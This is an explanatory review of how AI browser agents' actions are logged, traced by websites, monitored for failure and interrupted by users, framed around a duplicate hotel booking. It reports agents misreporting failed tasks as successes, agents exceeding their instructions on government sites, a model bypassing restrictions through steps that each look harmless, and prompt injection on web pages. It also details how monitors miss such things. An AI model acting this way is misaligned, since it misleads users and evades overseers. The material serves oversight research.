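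Some monitoring tools keep only recent history, which has a similar effect. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) analysed 45 real sessions with coding agents and found that 48.1% of the transcript data would fall outside a two-megabyte window. Nineteen of the sessions lasted more than a day. In a long session, the user's original instruction may well be among the first things lost.

### What privacy measures remove from an investigation

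A more complete log does more harm if it leaks. Pirch and colleagues note that an agent's message history contains tool results and intermediate reasoning, so it can include sensitive data that the user never sees on screen. Khan and K S found strings that looked like credentials in 1,326 raw records from 16 of the 45 sessions. They were confident about 208 of the matches, which came from five distinct access tokens.

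Researchers can avoid some of this by collecting less data. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for finding the cause of agent failures, ran its web tasks in an isolated browser without cookies or a personal profile. An agent that has to change a user's real booking can't work in such a browser.

**Redaction** removes or replaces sensitive text. Xu, Wang and colleagues (*Where the Evidence Lives*, 2026) tested how redacting logs affects fault repair and privacy. They created faults in data-processing workflows with made-up customers, such as returning the wrong customer's records. A diagnostic program then tried to repair each fault from an exported log, and an attack program tried to identify the requested customer from 32 candidates.

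With the full log, the workflow gave the correct output in all 210 faulty cases after the diagnostic program's repairs. The number fell to 140 when the exporter replaced text that looked like an email address or key, and also when it instead deleted the fields that named a record's owner. After either change, the diagnostic program missed all 60 faults that involved the wrong customer or a mixture of customers. The attack program could still single out the requested customer in more than 220 of 240 cases, because encoded copies of the identifiers remained elsewhere in the log.

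Two other methods worked better. In one, the exporter compared the records' customer with the requested customer and reported whether they matched. In the other, it gave each customer a pseudonym that stayed the same throughout a run. Both methods preserved all 210 correct outputs, and the attack program identified nobody. A separately written diagnostic program succeeded in all 42 of its cases with pseudonyms and in 39 with the comparison results. However, the pseudonym method covered the same identifier formats that the attack looked for, so other formats might still leak. Unless the exporter removed certain counts, an attacker who knew how many records each customer had could identify the customer in 97 of the 240 cases.

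In the hotel example, a consistent pseudonym would let an investigator see that both submissions were for the same guest without learning the guest's name. The investigator would still need the real name to match the submissions to the hotel's list.

Companies may also redact logs to protect their own methods. *RedAct* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) reports that selectively rewriting logs can hide the procedures an agent follows while preserving the evidence an auditor needs.

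**Encrypted fields** preserve the evidence for anyone with the key. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts the content of events by default and can disclose them one at a time. Without the key, an investigator may see that an action took place but not its date or price. If the provider holds the only key, it decides what a user can see in a dispute between them. Disclosing a single event can also mislead, since the second hotel submission looks normal without the first.

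*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a related design that stores the content outside the audit record. The record mostly contains identifiers, labels and hashes that point to the full content. If that content is lost, a hash can still confirm that a saved copy is genuine, but nobody can reconstruct a page from the hash. Hashing also gives weak protection to predictable values such as a room price, because an attacker can hash every likely price and compare the results with the recorded hash.

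**Role-specific views** give each reader only part of the record. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, suggest that an auditor needs the permissions and policy versions, while a user needs a clear account of the important actions and what they can still change. Someone else affected by an action may need only that action, the authority behind it, the responsible organisation and a way to have it corrected. Because a short summary can omit a detail the user needs to challenge a decision, Shi and DiFranzo want every view to carry the same action identifier and link to the same source record. A user can then point to "step 12" and an auditor can open the full entry.

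**Retention limits** remove evidence by age, regardless of importance. If a provider deletes logs after 30 days, a user who learns of the duplicate booking from a no-show charge two months later will find no log of it. The law may set minimum or maximum retention periods. Deleting the oldest entries also removes the start of the hash chain, so no one can verify the rest unless the provider keeps the last deleted entry's hash. Kodathala's gateway instead erases the encrypted content and keeps the rows, so anyone can still verify the chain. An investigator could then establish that the gateway allowed two booking requests, but not which nights they were for.

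## What the website can trace for itself

So far, the hotel's list of bookings has served as a check on the agent's log. A website's operator usually keeps much more than such a list, including a log of every request with its time and the account it came from. The agent's provider normally can't alter these records or leave entries out of them. However, the records rarely show whether a person or an agent made a request. To find out, the operator has to rely on agents to identify themselves or guess from how a visitor behaves.

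### What the site receives from an agent in a user's session

Because the agent uses the hotel guest's logged-in session, the hotel's server receives a valid login and a correctly completed form. In the talk *Enterprise Browser Observations*, Ye (2026), a product manager at the Chinese security company 360, points out that nothing in the web request distinguishes an agent from a person. The login shows that the user was present, but not that they delegated anything to an agent.

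Website operators have traditionally looked for bots by IP address, which indicates the network a request came from, and by the *user agent string*, a line of text with the browser's name and version. Neither helps much with AI agents. According to *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), many agents use a browser based on Chromium, the open-source software behind Chrome, and some run on the user's own computer. Requests from an agent on the user's computer come from a home connection and an ordinary-looking browser.

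A single session can also contain both human and agent activity. In *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, Lee and Elmore describe a person who browses a shop and then hands the checkout to an assistant. They work for Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for many websites, and its system checks visitors' behaviour throughout a session. On one day the system made 206 million checks across about 73,000 domains. They report that sessions often shift from human to agent and back, but they don't give error rates or say how often this happens. In the hotel example, the guest signs in, the agent submits the form twice, and the guest then looks through the bookings. Labelling the whole session as human or agent would be wrong for part of it, so the hotel would need to label individual requests.

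### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets automated software sign its web requests. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the current version, which works roughly as follows:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one, normally in a directory at a fixed address on its own domain.
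2. When the agent makes a request, its software signs parts of the request with the private key. It adds a header called Signature-Agent, which contains the web address of the published keys, and an identifier for the key it used.
3. The signature has a limited lifetime. This restricts how long somebody who has copied the request can send it again.
4. The website, or a proxy in front of it, fetches the published keys or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature. Until the check succeeds, the site must not base any decision on the header, because anybody can put any address in it.
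5. If the signature is valid, the site can log the operator's web address as the source of the request.

The site identifies an operator by its address rather than its key, so the operator can replace its keys without losing its identity. The operator publishes the new key next to the old one and later removes the old key. A hotel that wants to recheck a signature months later should therefore save the public key with its log.

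The signature also only has to cover the site's host name or the full address of the page. A booking form usually sends the date and price in the body of the request, which a minimal signature doesn't protect. Such a signature would support the claim that the agent sent the hotel a request, but not that the request was for 14 May at 240 euros.

### Standards status and adoption

The IETF's *WG Action* (2025) announced a working group for this signing method on 23 October 2025. The group planned to submit a specification for approval by April 2026, according to its charter, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*. The draft by Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, only became a working-group document on 1 September 2026. It is still at version 00 and may change.

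Several bot-detection companies can already check signatures, but hardly any of the products in the *2025 AI Agent Index* provided them. Wang and colleagues list four agents that don't: OpenAI's Atlas browser, Perplexity's Comet browser, and the open-source agents Browser Use and Skyvern. All four ran locally in their study, a setup that gives websites the fewest other clues.

A related draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), proposes giving sites more information about the agents that do sign. An agent's operator would publish a file stating its identity, its purpose, how many requests to expect and which keys it uses. Sites would still have to decide whether to believe the operator's statements.

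### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that somebody with a key published at a particular address signed the covered parts of the request. After a mistake, this gives the hotel an operator to contact. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can also abandon one address and set up another. The protocol is meant for honest operators that want websites to recognise them.

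Web Bot Auth doesn't cover the user's permission. Its working group's charter excludes authenticating the person an agent acts for, and the draft doesn't define delegation. If the hotel agent had used Web Bot Auth, both of its submissions would have had valid signatures, although the guest had permitted only one new stay. Evidence of that permission would have to come from the authorisation record or, for a purchase, from a signed payment mandate.

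### Recognising agents that don't identify themselves

To test how well an existing defence finds agents, Wang and colleagues turned on the AI-bot blocking in Cloudflare's free plan and sent seven agents to a test site. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents finished their tasks. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it had identified itself.

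The alternative is *fingerprinting*, which means recognising software by the combination of small traces it leaves. Wang and colleagues recorded browser fingerprints, which consist of properties such as screen size, installed fonts and time zone, and behavioural fingerprints, which describe how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. The seven agents each completed about 1,000 runs of three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum. For comparison, the researchers collected 546 sessions from 56 students.

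The agents behaved differently from the students. Their pointers jumped straight to each click instead of moving across the page as a person's does. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted text into fields, and Manus typed with an average gap of 1.4 milliseconds between keys. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted with the Windows shortcut.

A classifier trained on the behavioural fingerprints distinguished the agents from the students and from each other with an F1 score of 0.999. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false identifications. Using browser fingerprints alone gave a score of 0.82, and using both kinds gave 1.

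These scores fell when the researchers tested the classifier on a task it had not seen in training. Behaviour alone scored 0.63 to 0.80, depending on the task. The combined fingerprints scored 0.93 to 0.97, but they may not do as well on real websites. The agents ran on a few test machines and cloud systems, while the students used their own computers, so the browser fingerprints partly identified the machines. An agent running in the hotel guest's own browser would share most of the guest's browser fingerprint.

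In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) added network signals, such as request timing and the settings a browser uses to open an encrypted connection. They ran six agents 30 times each on one test site and compared them with 30 people and three traditional web crawlers. Behaviour alone identified every agent and every person correctly. The other kinds of signal, each used alone, were 77% to 86% accurate across the whole set. Neither the connection settings nor the request headers ever identified Gemini correctly, because its traffic was almost identical to Claude's and ChatGPT's.

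This result also depends on the setting. Four of the six agents mostly used a version of Chrome that runs without a visible window, and their request headers revealed it. An agent in a user's normal browser wouldn't give that clue. All the human participants used a researcher's laptop, so the network signals for "human" may reflect little more than that computer. When Kang and colleagues removed the features most closely tied to the device, though, the combined score was still 100%. They didn't test newer versions of the agents, which may behave differently.

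In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) asked the narrower question of whether a website can tell which model drives a visitor, assuming the visitor is an agent. They ran 14 models through the same harness on Wikipedia and Amazon, and recorded only the actions and their timing. The average F1 score over all 14 models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the task, against about 7% for guessing. The paper's headline score of 96% is for a single model.

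The classifiers had learned to recognise combinations of model, harness and website. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a classifier on one website and tested it on the other, its score fell below 30%. In a smaller test with six models, changing the harness reduced the score to about chance. Training on both harnesses restored it to between 74% and 81%, so a site would need training examples from every common harness. Even correctly identifying the model might not help the hotel much, because many companies build agents on the same model.

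None of these experiments measured how often a classifier would wrongly flag people as agents on a busy website. If 1% of visits came from agents, a classifier that caught all of them but also flagged 1% of the people would be wrong in about half of its alarms. The experiments are too small to rule out a 1% error rate. Wang and colleagues tested on a fifth of their data, which included only about 110 human sessions, and a classifier with an error rate of nearly 3% could get all of those right by luck. A fingerprint is therefore a reasonable lead when the hotel already suspects a duplicate, but it is too unreliable to justify rejecting a guest's complaint.

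### The privacy objection to fingerprinting

To find the agents, a website has to record how everybody types and moves the mouse, and the same data can identify individual people. Kang and colleagues cite a study of 150,000 users by Crichton and colleagues, who found that people lose 78% to 85% of their anonymity within the first minute of a new browsing session.

The objection is weaker when the visitor has signed in, because the hotel already knows whose account it is. Even then, a record of someone's typing and mouse movements is much more than a booking requires. The hotel could protect guests better by keeping only the classifier's result and deleting the raw data, but then nobody could recheck that result in a dispute.

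Fingerprinting can also expose the agent's user to attack. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that a hostile site could identify the model and then show it a prompt injection known to work on that model. Other visitors would see a normal page, so an auditor using a different model might never find the attack. The researchers tried to disguise the agent by adding random delays between its actions. This made the original classifier less accurate, but retraining it on delayed actions restored most of its accuracy.

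Web Bot Auth is less intrusive, because only the agent has to identify itself. Rescorla and Barnes (2026) go further in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, proposing a way for sites to admit wanted bots and limit how many requests they make without linking any request to a specific sender. That may suit a news site that only wants to control how much a bot reads, but it would be a poor fit for the hotel, which needs to find out who sent a particular booking.

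### Matching the site's log with the agent's

Once the hotel knows that an agent was involved, somebody still has to match each booking to a step in the agent's log. The simplest way is to compare accounts and times. Kang and colleagues joined two logs from their test site by IP address, session identifier and time. They ran the crawlers one at a time with a gap in between so that no two sessions could overlap, but the operator of a real website can't space out its visitors this way.

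Suppose the hotel's log shows booking 881 at 10:02:07 and booking 882 at 10:02:43, and the agent's log shows submissions starting at 10:02:05 and 10:02:41. Each booking appears to match the submission that started two seconds earlier. But if the hotel's clock were 36 seconds fast, it would have logged booking 881 at 10:02:43, and that booking would appear to come from the second submission.

A booking number is more reliable, but the agent only learns it from the confirmation. It can therefore be used to trace the second submission but not the first, which is the one that needs investigating. A better method is for the harness to create a *request identifier* before it submits the form, save it in its start event, and send it with the form. The hotel then stores the identifier next to the booking.

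| What both logs contain | First submission (no reply) | Second submission (confirmed) |
|---|---|---|
| Account and time | Probably booking 881 | Probably booking 882 |
| Booking number | No match, as the agent never received the number | Booking 882 |
| Request identifier | Booking 881 | Booking 882 |

The request identifier also helps explain bookings that are missing from the agent's log. A booking without an identifier probably came from the guest, other software or a route that the harness doesn't cover.

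Request identifiers only work if both sides cooperate. An ordinary booking form has no field for one. The harness could send it in a header, but this only helps if the hotel saves that header with the booking. A Web Bot Auth signature could also serve as the identifier if the agent creates a new one for each request and both sides log it. With either method, the agent's provider can send the identifiers of the disputed steps and the hotel can reply with the matching bookings, so they don't need to exchange full logs.

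Ye says that no common audit standard exists and that AI companies have little motivation to push for one. 360's business browser signs the agent's outgoing traffic so that a customer's IT department can trace it. Tracing is easier inside one company, where the same department can manage the browsers and the logs, than between a hotel and an agent provider.

### Late discovery on government websites

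A website operator that can't trace agents' actions well may have to rely on an agent's developer to learn of an incident. An OpenAI agent accessed the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

These dates don't show whether the portal's operator had noticed anything itself. If it hadn't, it would have had no reason to protect the relevant logs from routine deletion during those 12 weeks, and it couldn't have warned anyone affected. A verified signature in the portal's own log could have shown on the first day that an agent was there, but not that the agent lacked permission.

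In a similar case in the United States, OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that it was reviewing several incidents from the previous few months on federal government websites. Business Day reports that agents searching these sites exceeded their instructions while gathering and distributing information. Within hours, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models.

Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to break into a Department of Education website. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. A valid signature matching OpenAI's published keys would be much stronger evidence of where the agents came from. A missing signature would not rule OpenAI out, since signing is voluntary and an agent that exceeds its instructions may send requests through software that doesn't sign them.

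## Detecting that a sequence of actions has gone wrong

The records covered so far help people reconstruct a run afterwards. Stopping an agent partway requires noticing the problem during the run. Because the user may not be watching, software usually checks the agent's actions and pauses the run when they break a rule or look wrong.

The tests by Yin and colleagues showed that an agent's own reports can't be relied on to detect that its actions have gone wrong. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 361 computer tasks, some in a browser. It failed 71, and in 64 of those it finished by claiming success. It never used the command for reporting failure.

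### Limits on steps, time and spending

A step limit is the easiest signal to build. The harness counts the agent's steps and ends the run at a maximum, such as 50, the example given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). This requires no understanding of the task and ensures that every run ends. However, an agent that goes wrong at step 4 can continue for another 46 steps, and the limit can also cut off an agent that is only slow. In *BrowserForge*'s error analysis, 8% of runs used up all 30 steps without entering one of the common loops.

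Step and time limits affect each other. *WebFovea* (2026) describes an agent for live websites that calls a model and loads a page at every step, so it often reaches the time limit before the step limit. Raising only one limit changes little. The harness also limits how often the agent can use particular actions, and rejects further attempts with an explanation.

For a hotel booking, a harness could allow unlimited scrolling but only one submission of the booking form. This limit would have prevented the duplicate booking in the hotel example. It would also block a harmless second attempt after the site rejected the form over a missing phone number, so the harness should ask the user about a second attempt instead of ending the task.

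The effect of a spending limit depends on what it counts. A limit of €250 per booking allows both €240 submissions, while a limit of €250 for the whole task blocks the second, but only if the harness counts the first as money spent while its outcome is still unknown. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* recommends monitoring consumption and cutting off failing agents automatically, but suggests no figures.

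### Repeated actions and missing progress

A harness can also check whether an agent is stuck. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) defines a repetitive action as the same tool call with the same inputs for at least three turns in a row. This rule would also flag an agent that sensibly refreshes a page while waiting for a result. *DeLoop* (2026) therefore counts a repeated call as a loop only if it also returns the same result. The web agents in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) stop when they repeat an action more than three times on an unchanged page, or after three invalid actions in a row.

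Clicks are harder to compare, because an agent aiming at the same button may click a few pixels from where it clicked before. *CANDID* (2026) treats nearby clicks as the same action. When its rule detects a repetition, it asks the model to examine the task, the current screenshot and the recent steps before it intervenes. This may prevent some false alarms, but it relies on the judgement of the same model that may be stuck.

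None of these rules would have caught the duplicate hotel booking. The agent submitted the form only twice and got a different response each time, so it wasn't a loop by DeLoop's definition. Loop detectors are designed to catch wasted effort, but here the repeated action worked. For actions with effects, a harness needs a stricter rule, such as pausing before the first repeat if the outcome of the first attempt is unknown.

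A lack of progress is a broader signal. A harness can require a progress report every few steps and pause if none arrives, but checking whether the page or the task's saved state has changed is safer. The agent's reasoning can also provide clues. Kumar and colleagues searched it for phrases such as "going in circles" and "not working", and found them in 83% of failed runs but also in 45% of successful ones. Pausing at the first such phrase would therefore interrupt nearly half the runs that were going to succeed.

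Combining several weak signals can work better. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) combined 31 simple measures, including counts of repeated actions and errors, into a single risk score. In one run, an agent had to find young cats in Seattle on a site whose location field already contained "Columbus, OH". The agent's text was added to the old text instead of replacing it. It submitted the combined text at step 3 and then kept retyping it. The risk score crossed the alarm threshold at step 6, ten steps before the test environment's rule against repetition ended the run. A monitor based on the model's confidence in its output never raised an alarm.

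### LEASH: checks before and after each action

Michelson, Bibal and Minton (2026), in *Agents on a LEASH*, propose dividing a task into very small steps and checking the page before and after each one. For example, a LEASH agent enters a username as follows:

1. **Check before:** The agent looks for a username field. If there isn't one, it is probably on the wrong page.
2. **Action:** The agent types the username.
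3. **Check after:** The agent reads the field and compares its content with the intended username.

Each check compares the current page with the state a developer has described for that step. If the two don't match, the agent exits and waits for its next run, and the developer can see from the log which check failed.

Michelson and colleagues tested this on the live submission site of the *Journal of AI Research*. For each new paper, the agent checked that the file was a PDF in the journal's format, that the authors matched those entered on the site, and that the authors had answered the required questions. It wrote its verdict and reasons in a spreadsheet, and a person decided what to do next. Between 19 October and 3 November 2025, it produced 91 verdicts, of which nine were wrong. In some of these, the agent judged the quality of the authors' answers, although it had been told only to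 check that the answers existed. The checks before and after each step couldn't catch this error, because the agent had opened the right page and read the right text.

For comparison, Michelson and colleagues gave the same job to Perplexity's Comet browser on a local copy of the site with five sample papers. LEASH assessed every paper correctly in all three runs. Comet did so in one run, scored 60% in another and did not finish the third, in which it invented six web addresses and tried to use an interface meant for other software. Three runs are too few to measure how often Comet does this, and Comet worked from one general prompt while LEASH had a detailed plan.

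The case study is better evidence that LEASH can do useful work than that it prevents harmful actions. The agent mostly read pages and wrote its verdicts elsewhere, so it never had to submit anything like a booking. Michelson and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to rule out harmful side effects from the hundreds of small interactions in a task. A language model carries out the checks and can get them wrong. Some of the checks are also weak. For example, after clicking "Login", the agent confirms that the button has disappeared, but the button would also be missing from an error page.

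In the hotel example, a check after the first submission would have found a timeout instead of a confirmation and ended the run before the second submission. But the next run could still make a duplicate booking unless it began by looking for an existing one, and it might look before the first booking appears. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists delayed events as a cause of false alarms and recommends handling late records explicitly. A harness that doesn't find the booking should therefore record it as "not seen yet" and check again before allowing another attempt.

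### Chrome and Edge: does the action fit the task?

LEASH needs a developer to write the steps in advance. That is impractical for a general browser agent, since its users can ask for almost anything. Chrome and Edge instead compare the agent's next action with the user's request.

**Chrome's User Alignment Critic** is a separate model that checks whether each action the main model proposes serves the user's stated goal. According to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), the critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content. If it rejects the action, it sends feedback to the main model, which makes a new plan. After repeated rejections, the main model can return control to the user.

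Keeping page content away from the critic protects it from prompt injection, because a hidden instruction on a page can mislead the main model without reaching the critic. But the critic also has less information, so it may not detect that the main model has misread a price, or that the "success" message after the previous step was false. It would probably approve the second hotel submission, since the user wanted to book a room on 14 May. Whether it could recognise the submission as a repeat depends on the metadata, and Parker doesn't list what that includes.

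Unlike Chrome's design, the DeAction guard in *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reviews each proposed action together with the current screenshot and a summary of earlier steps. This lets it predict what a click at a certain position is likely to do. But well-disguised malicious instructions sometimes misled it, a risk that Chrome's design avoids.

Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025) describes a **relevance check** in a preview of Edge's browser agent. A secondary model checks for signs that the agent has drifted from the original task, focusing more on the website than on individual actions. If a site seems unrelated to the task, Edge pauses, identifies the site and prompts the user to continue or cancel.

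This could catch an agent that a malicious page has sent to the user's webmail. It would not have helped with the hotel booking, because every mistake happened on the hotel's own site. It could also interrupt legitimate tasks, for example when a hotel takes payment through another company's website. The user then has to decide whether the unfamiliar site is part of the task, and Microsoft's prompt gives no reason for the agent's visit.

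Microsoft was also testing a method called Task Tracker, which compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads outside content. This might reveal drift before the agent acts on it, but a company using another developer's model may not have access to that activity. Both companies' descriptions date from late 2025, and neither gives a detection or false-alarm rate.

### Departure from an agent's usual behaviour

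A *behavioural baseline* is a record of what an agent normally does, such as how many requests it makes, how much data it reads and how often it encounters errors. Monitoring software raises an alarm when a measurement falls too far outside its usual range. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends choosing the measurements separately for each agent, because generic thresholds cause either false alarms or missed problems. For example, the operator of a customer-support agent might track how many emails the agent sends and how often it retrieves other customers' data.

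A booking agent's operator could track the number of bookings per task. If the agent normally makes one, a task with two would stand out, but the extra booking would be hard to notice in a daily total for thousands of users. Comparing the agent with its past behaviour also can't reveal a mistake it has always made.

A monitor's baseline for normal behavior can become outdated when the agent changes. The monitor CURA learns what normal steps look like from successful runs, using signals such as the length of the model's output and how the screen changes. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the task-planning model but kept the old alarm threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled. Operators should therefore recalibrate the monitor after a model update, which is easier if the action records include the model's version.

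### Monitoring the whole sequence

Some problems can be seen only across several steps. The two hotel submissions, for example, exceeded the user's permission only when taken together. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a model that checks actions one at a time before they run, and reports that 17.5% of the harmful cases the model missed involved risks that built up over several steps.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a monitor that reviews everything an agent has done so far for signs that the agent is working around a user's instruction or a safety boundary. OpenAI built it after an internal model designed to work for long periods bypassed restrictions through steps that could each look acceptable. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

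OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It published no detection or false-alarm rates, and its examples involve software work rather than shopping or booking.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 steps is abnormal, and that a detector catches 90% of abnormal steps and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. These figures are illustrative. For 100,000 steps, they give:

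| | Steps | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 90 |
| Normal | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,089 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8%, are real, because there are so many normal steps that even a 1% false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than real ones. Catching every abnormal step would raise the share of real alarms to only about 9%, while reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 47%. At the 1% rate, a run of 30 normal steps has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent.

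Three experiments from 2026 measured rates. Pan and colleagues' results are for the best version of their monitor on each of two sets of web tasks.

| Experiment | What the monitor judged | Problems caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, strict setting | Whole runs on websites | 24% and 23% | At most 5% of successful runs |
| Pan and colleagues, loose setting | Whole runs on websites | 44% and 45% | At most 20% of successful runs |
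| Kumar and colleagues | Whole runs on a computer | 42%, but 22% for browser tasks | 6.6% of successful runs |
| Ning and colleagues | Single steps on a computer | 77% | About 7% of normal steps |

Ning and colleagues report that 90% of their guard's alarms were correct, and the last false-alarm rate is calculated from that precision. The precision is high partly because 44% of the steps in their test set were abnormal. If only 1 step in 1,000 were abnormal, about 1% of the same guard's alarms would be correct. The rates for Pan and colleagues may also be optimistic, since they chose the best alarm thresholds using the same runs they report results on.

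CURA misses many failures in browser tasks because the agent, when it fails, often finishes quickly, with little repetition, and confidently claims success. In a case like the duplicate hotel booking, checking the hotel's list of bookings at the end would be more useful than a more sensitive monitor.

Monitoring whole runs makes the base rate less of a problem, because failed runs are much more common than abnormal steps. About a fifth of the runs in the experiment by Kumar and colleagues failed, so roughly 30 of CURA's 49 alarms were real. If only 1 run in 100 had failed, about 6% of the alarms would have been real at the same detection rates.

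### Choosing what an alarm does

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. When Kumar and colleagues simulated ending every flagged run, at a setting with 10% false alarms, the share of tasks completed fell from 80.3% to 72.3%. When they instead had a stronger model correct the agent after an alarm, the share rose to 84.5%, although some of the gain may come from giving those tasks a second attempt.

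When DeAction flags an action, it tells the agent what is wrong and asks for a different action. In live tests it flagged 16% of steps, but the success rate on ordinary tasks fell by only about two percentage points for one agent and rose slightly or moderately for the other two. The tests included attacks, so the share of flagged steps would probably be lower in everyday use. If the user were asked about 16% of steps instead, a 30-step task would have about five interruptions, and the user would probably stop reading them.

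An operator can also change the threshold at which a monitor raises an alarm. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reports that a monitor of coding agents raised no false alarms at a strict setting but caught only 11.3% of failures. At a looser setting, it caught 85.2% of failures, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. The strict setting suits an automatic stop, while the looser one is better for alerting a person who can check what happened.

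For agents on websites, it makes sense to concentrate checks on actions that are about to have an effect. If the 100,000 steps in the earlier calculation included 1,000 form submissions, and half of the 100 abnormal steps were among them, checking only the submissions with the same detector would produce about 45 real alarms and 10 false ones. The detector would miss the other 50 abnormal steps, but many of those would be needless clicks or scrolling, which take some of the user's time and leave nothing to undo. The false-alarm rate may be higher for submissions than for ordinary steps, since 43.6% of StepGuard's false alarms involved harmless uses of sensitive tools. An operator would have to measure the rate on real bookings and payments before relying on the check.

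## Pause, stop and takeover controls for users

Monitors often leave the user to decide what to do about an alarm, and sometimes the user notices a problem first. In the hotel example, the user saw something odd and pressed Stop before the agent cancelled the old booking. This worked only because the user was watching at the right moment and knew where the button was. Browser agents differ in what they show while they work, how a user can interrupt them and which actions they take without asking.

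### How a user follows and interrupts a task

Chrome's auto browse feature has most of the controls found in other browser agents. The user describes a task, reviews Gemini's plan and clicks Start Task. An icon marks the tab that Gemini is using. According to Parker, the agent lists each step in a *work log* as it acts, so the user can follow along.

To end the task, the user clicks Stop or closes the tab, though this may not halt an action already under way. The user can instead click "Take over task", which starts a *takeover*: the agent waits while the user operates the page, and continues when the user clicks Resume. Google lists actions that Gemini should ask the user to confirm, including sending messages, changing the user's data and submitting web forms. For some steps, such as completing a payment or accepting terms of service, Gemini may ask the user to take over. Chrome should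 therefore have asked before both submissions of the hotel's booking form, although Google describes these confirmations only as an aim.

A takeover can leave a gap in the record. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* explains that the agent, since withdrawn, took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser, which protected passwords. But if a user cancelled a duplicate booking during a takeover, the screenshots would not show how it disappeared. The agent then tried to continue from its earlier state, so it might have missed the cancellation unless it checked the bookings again.

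People who investigate later may also be unable to see a work log. The compliance logs that businesses could retrieve included the same agent's conversations but not its individual actions. In the user's browsing history, Chrome marks the sites that Gemini visited. That would show that the agent had been on the hotel's site, but not that it had submitted a form twice.

### Controls in five browser agents

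Descriptions of these controls vary in age and detail. Microsoft's description covers a preview of Edge's agent, called Actions. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* are help pages for current products. For Perplexity's Comet browser, most details come from coverage of a November 2025 update, including ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* and The Technology Express' *Perplexity Upgrades Comet Assistant With Stronger AI Safeguards*.

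| Agent | Source and date | What the user sees | Pause or stop | Takeover | When the agent asks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome auto browse | Parker, December 2025; Google, undated | Log of each step | Stop button, or closing the tab | Yes, with a Resume button | Messages, forms, purchases, sensitive sites |
| Edge Actions | Microsoft, October 2025 | No log described | Cancel button in some prompts | Not described | Unapproved, sensitive or apparently unrelated sites |
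| ChatGPT cloud browser | OpenAI, undated | Progress in the conversation | Advice to stop, but no button described | Yes, through a link | New sites, bookings, payments |
| Claude in Chrome | Anthropic, undated | Permission history | No button described | Not described | Depends on the mode; purchases prohibited |
| Comet | ICAI and The Technology Express, about the November 2025 update | Log of clicks and scrolling in a side panel | Stop control | Not described | Sign-ins and purchases |

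A company may offer a control that it doesn't describe. For example, Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely* tells users to stop the task immediately if Claude opens unexpected websites, so a stop control presumably exists.

Claude in Chrome has three permission modes. In the manual mode, Claude asks before each action or, in an older version of the side panel, presents a plan for approval. In the automatic mode, now the default in the newer side panel, Claude checks each action for safety, blocks those it considers unsafe and asks only when needed. The third mode skips approvals. Anthropic's guide describes Claude as never pausing to ask in this mode, but also lists actions that need explicit permission in every mode, such as entering sensitive information. Given this inconsistency, users can't rely on being asked in the third mode.

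Claude is not allowed to make purchases in any mode. This rule would prevent a duplicate payment, but users also have to complete ordinary purchases themselves. It is unclear whether the rule covers booking a hotel room that the guest pays for on arrival.

Some permission prompts cover the website and others cover the action. Edge's mostly cover the website, while OpenAI separates the two. A user can allow ChatGPT to open a hotel's site without asking, but ChatGPT should still ask before it confirms a booking.

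According to *Perplexity Comet Assistant adds advanced multitasking and user permission controls* (Holguin, 2025), Comet keeps a permission for a specific interaction until the task ends. If submitting the booking form counted as one such interaction, the second submission could go through without a new approval. In organisations, administrators can choose "Always Allow", which lets Comet act without confirmation, according to Perplexity's *Managing Comet Assistant Permissions*. They can also restrict Comet to reading on particular domains.

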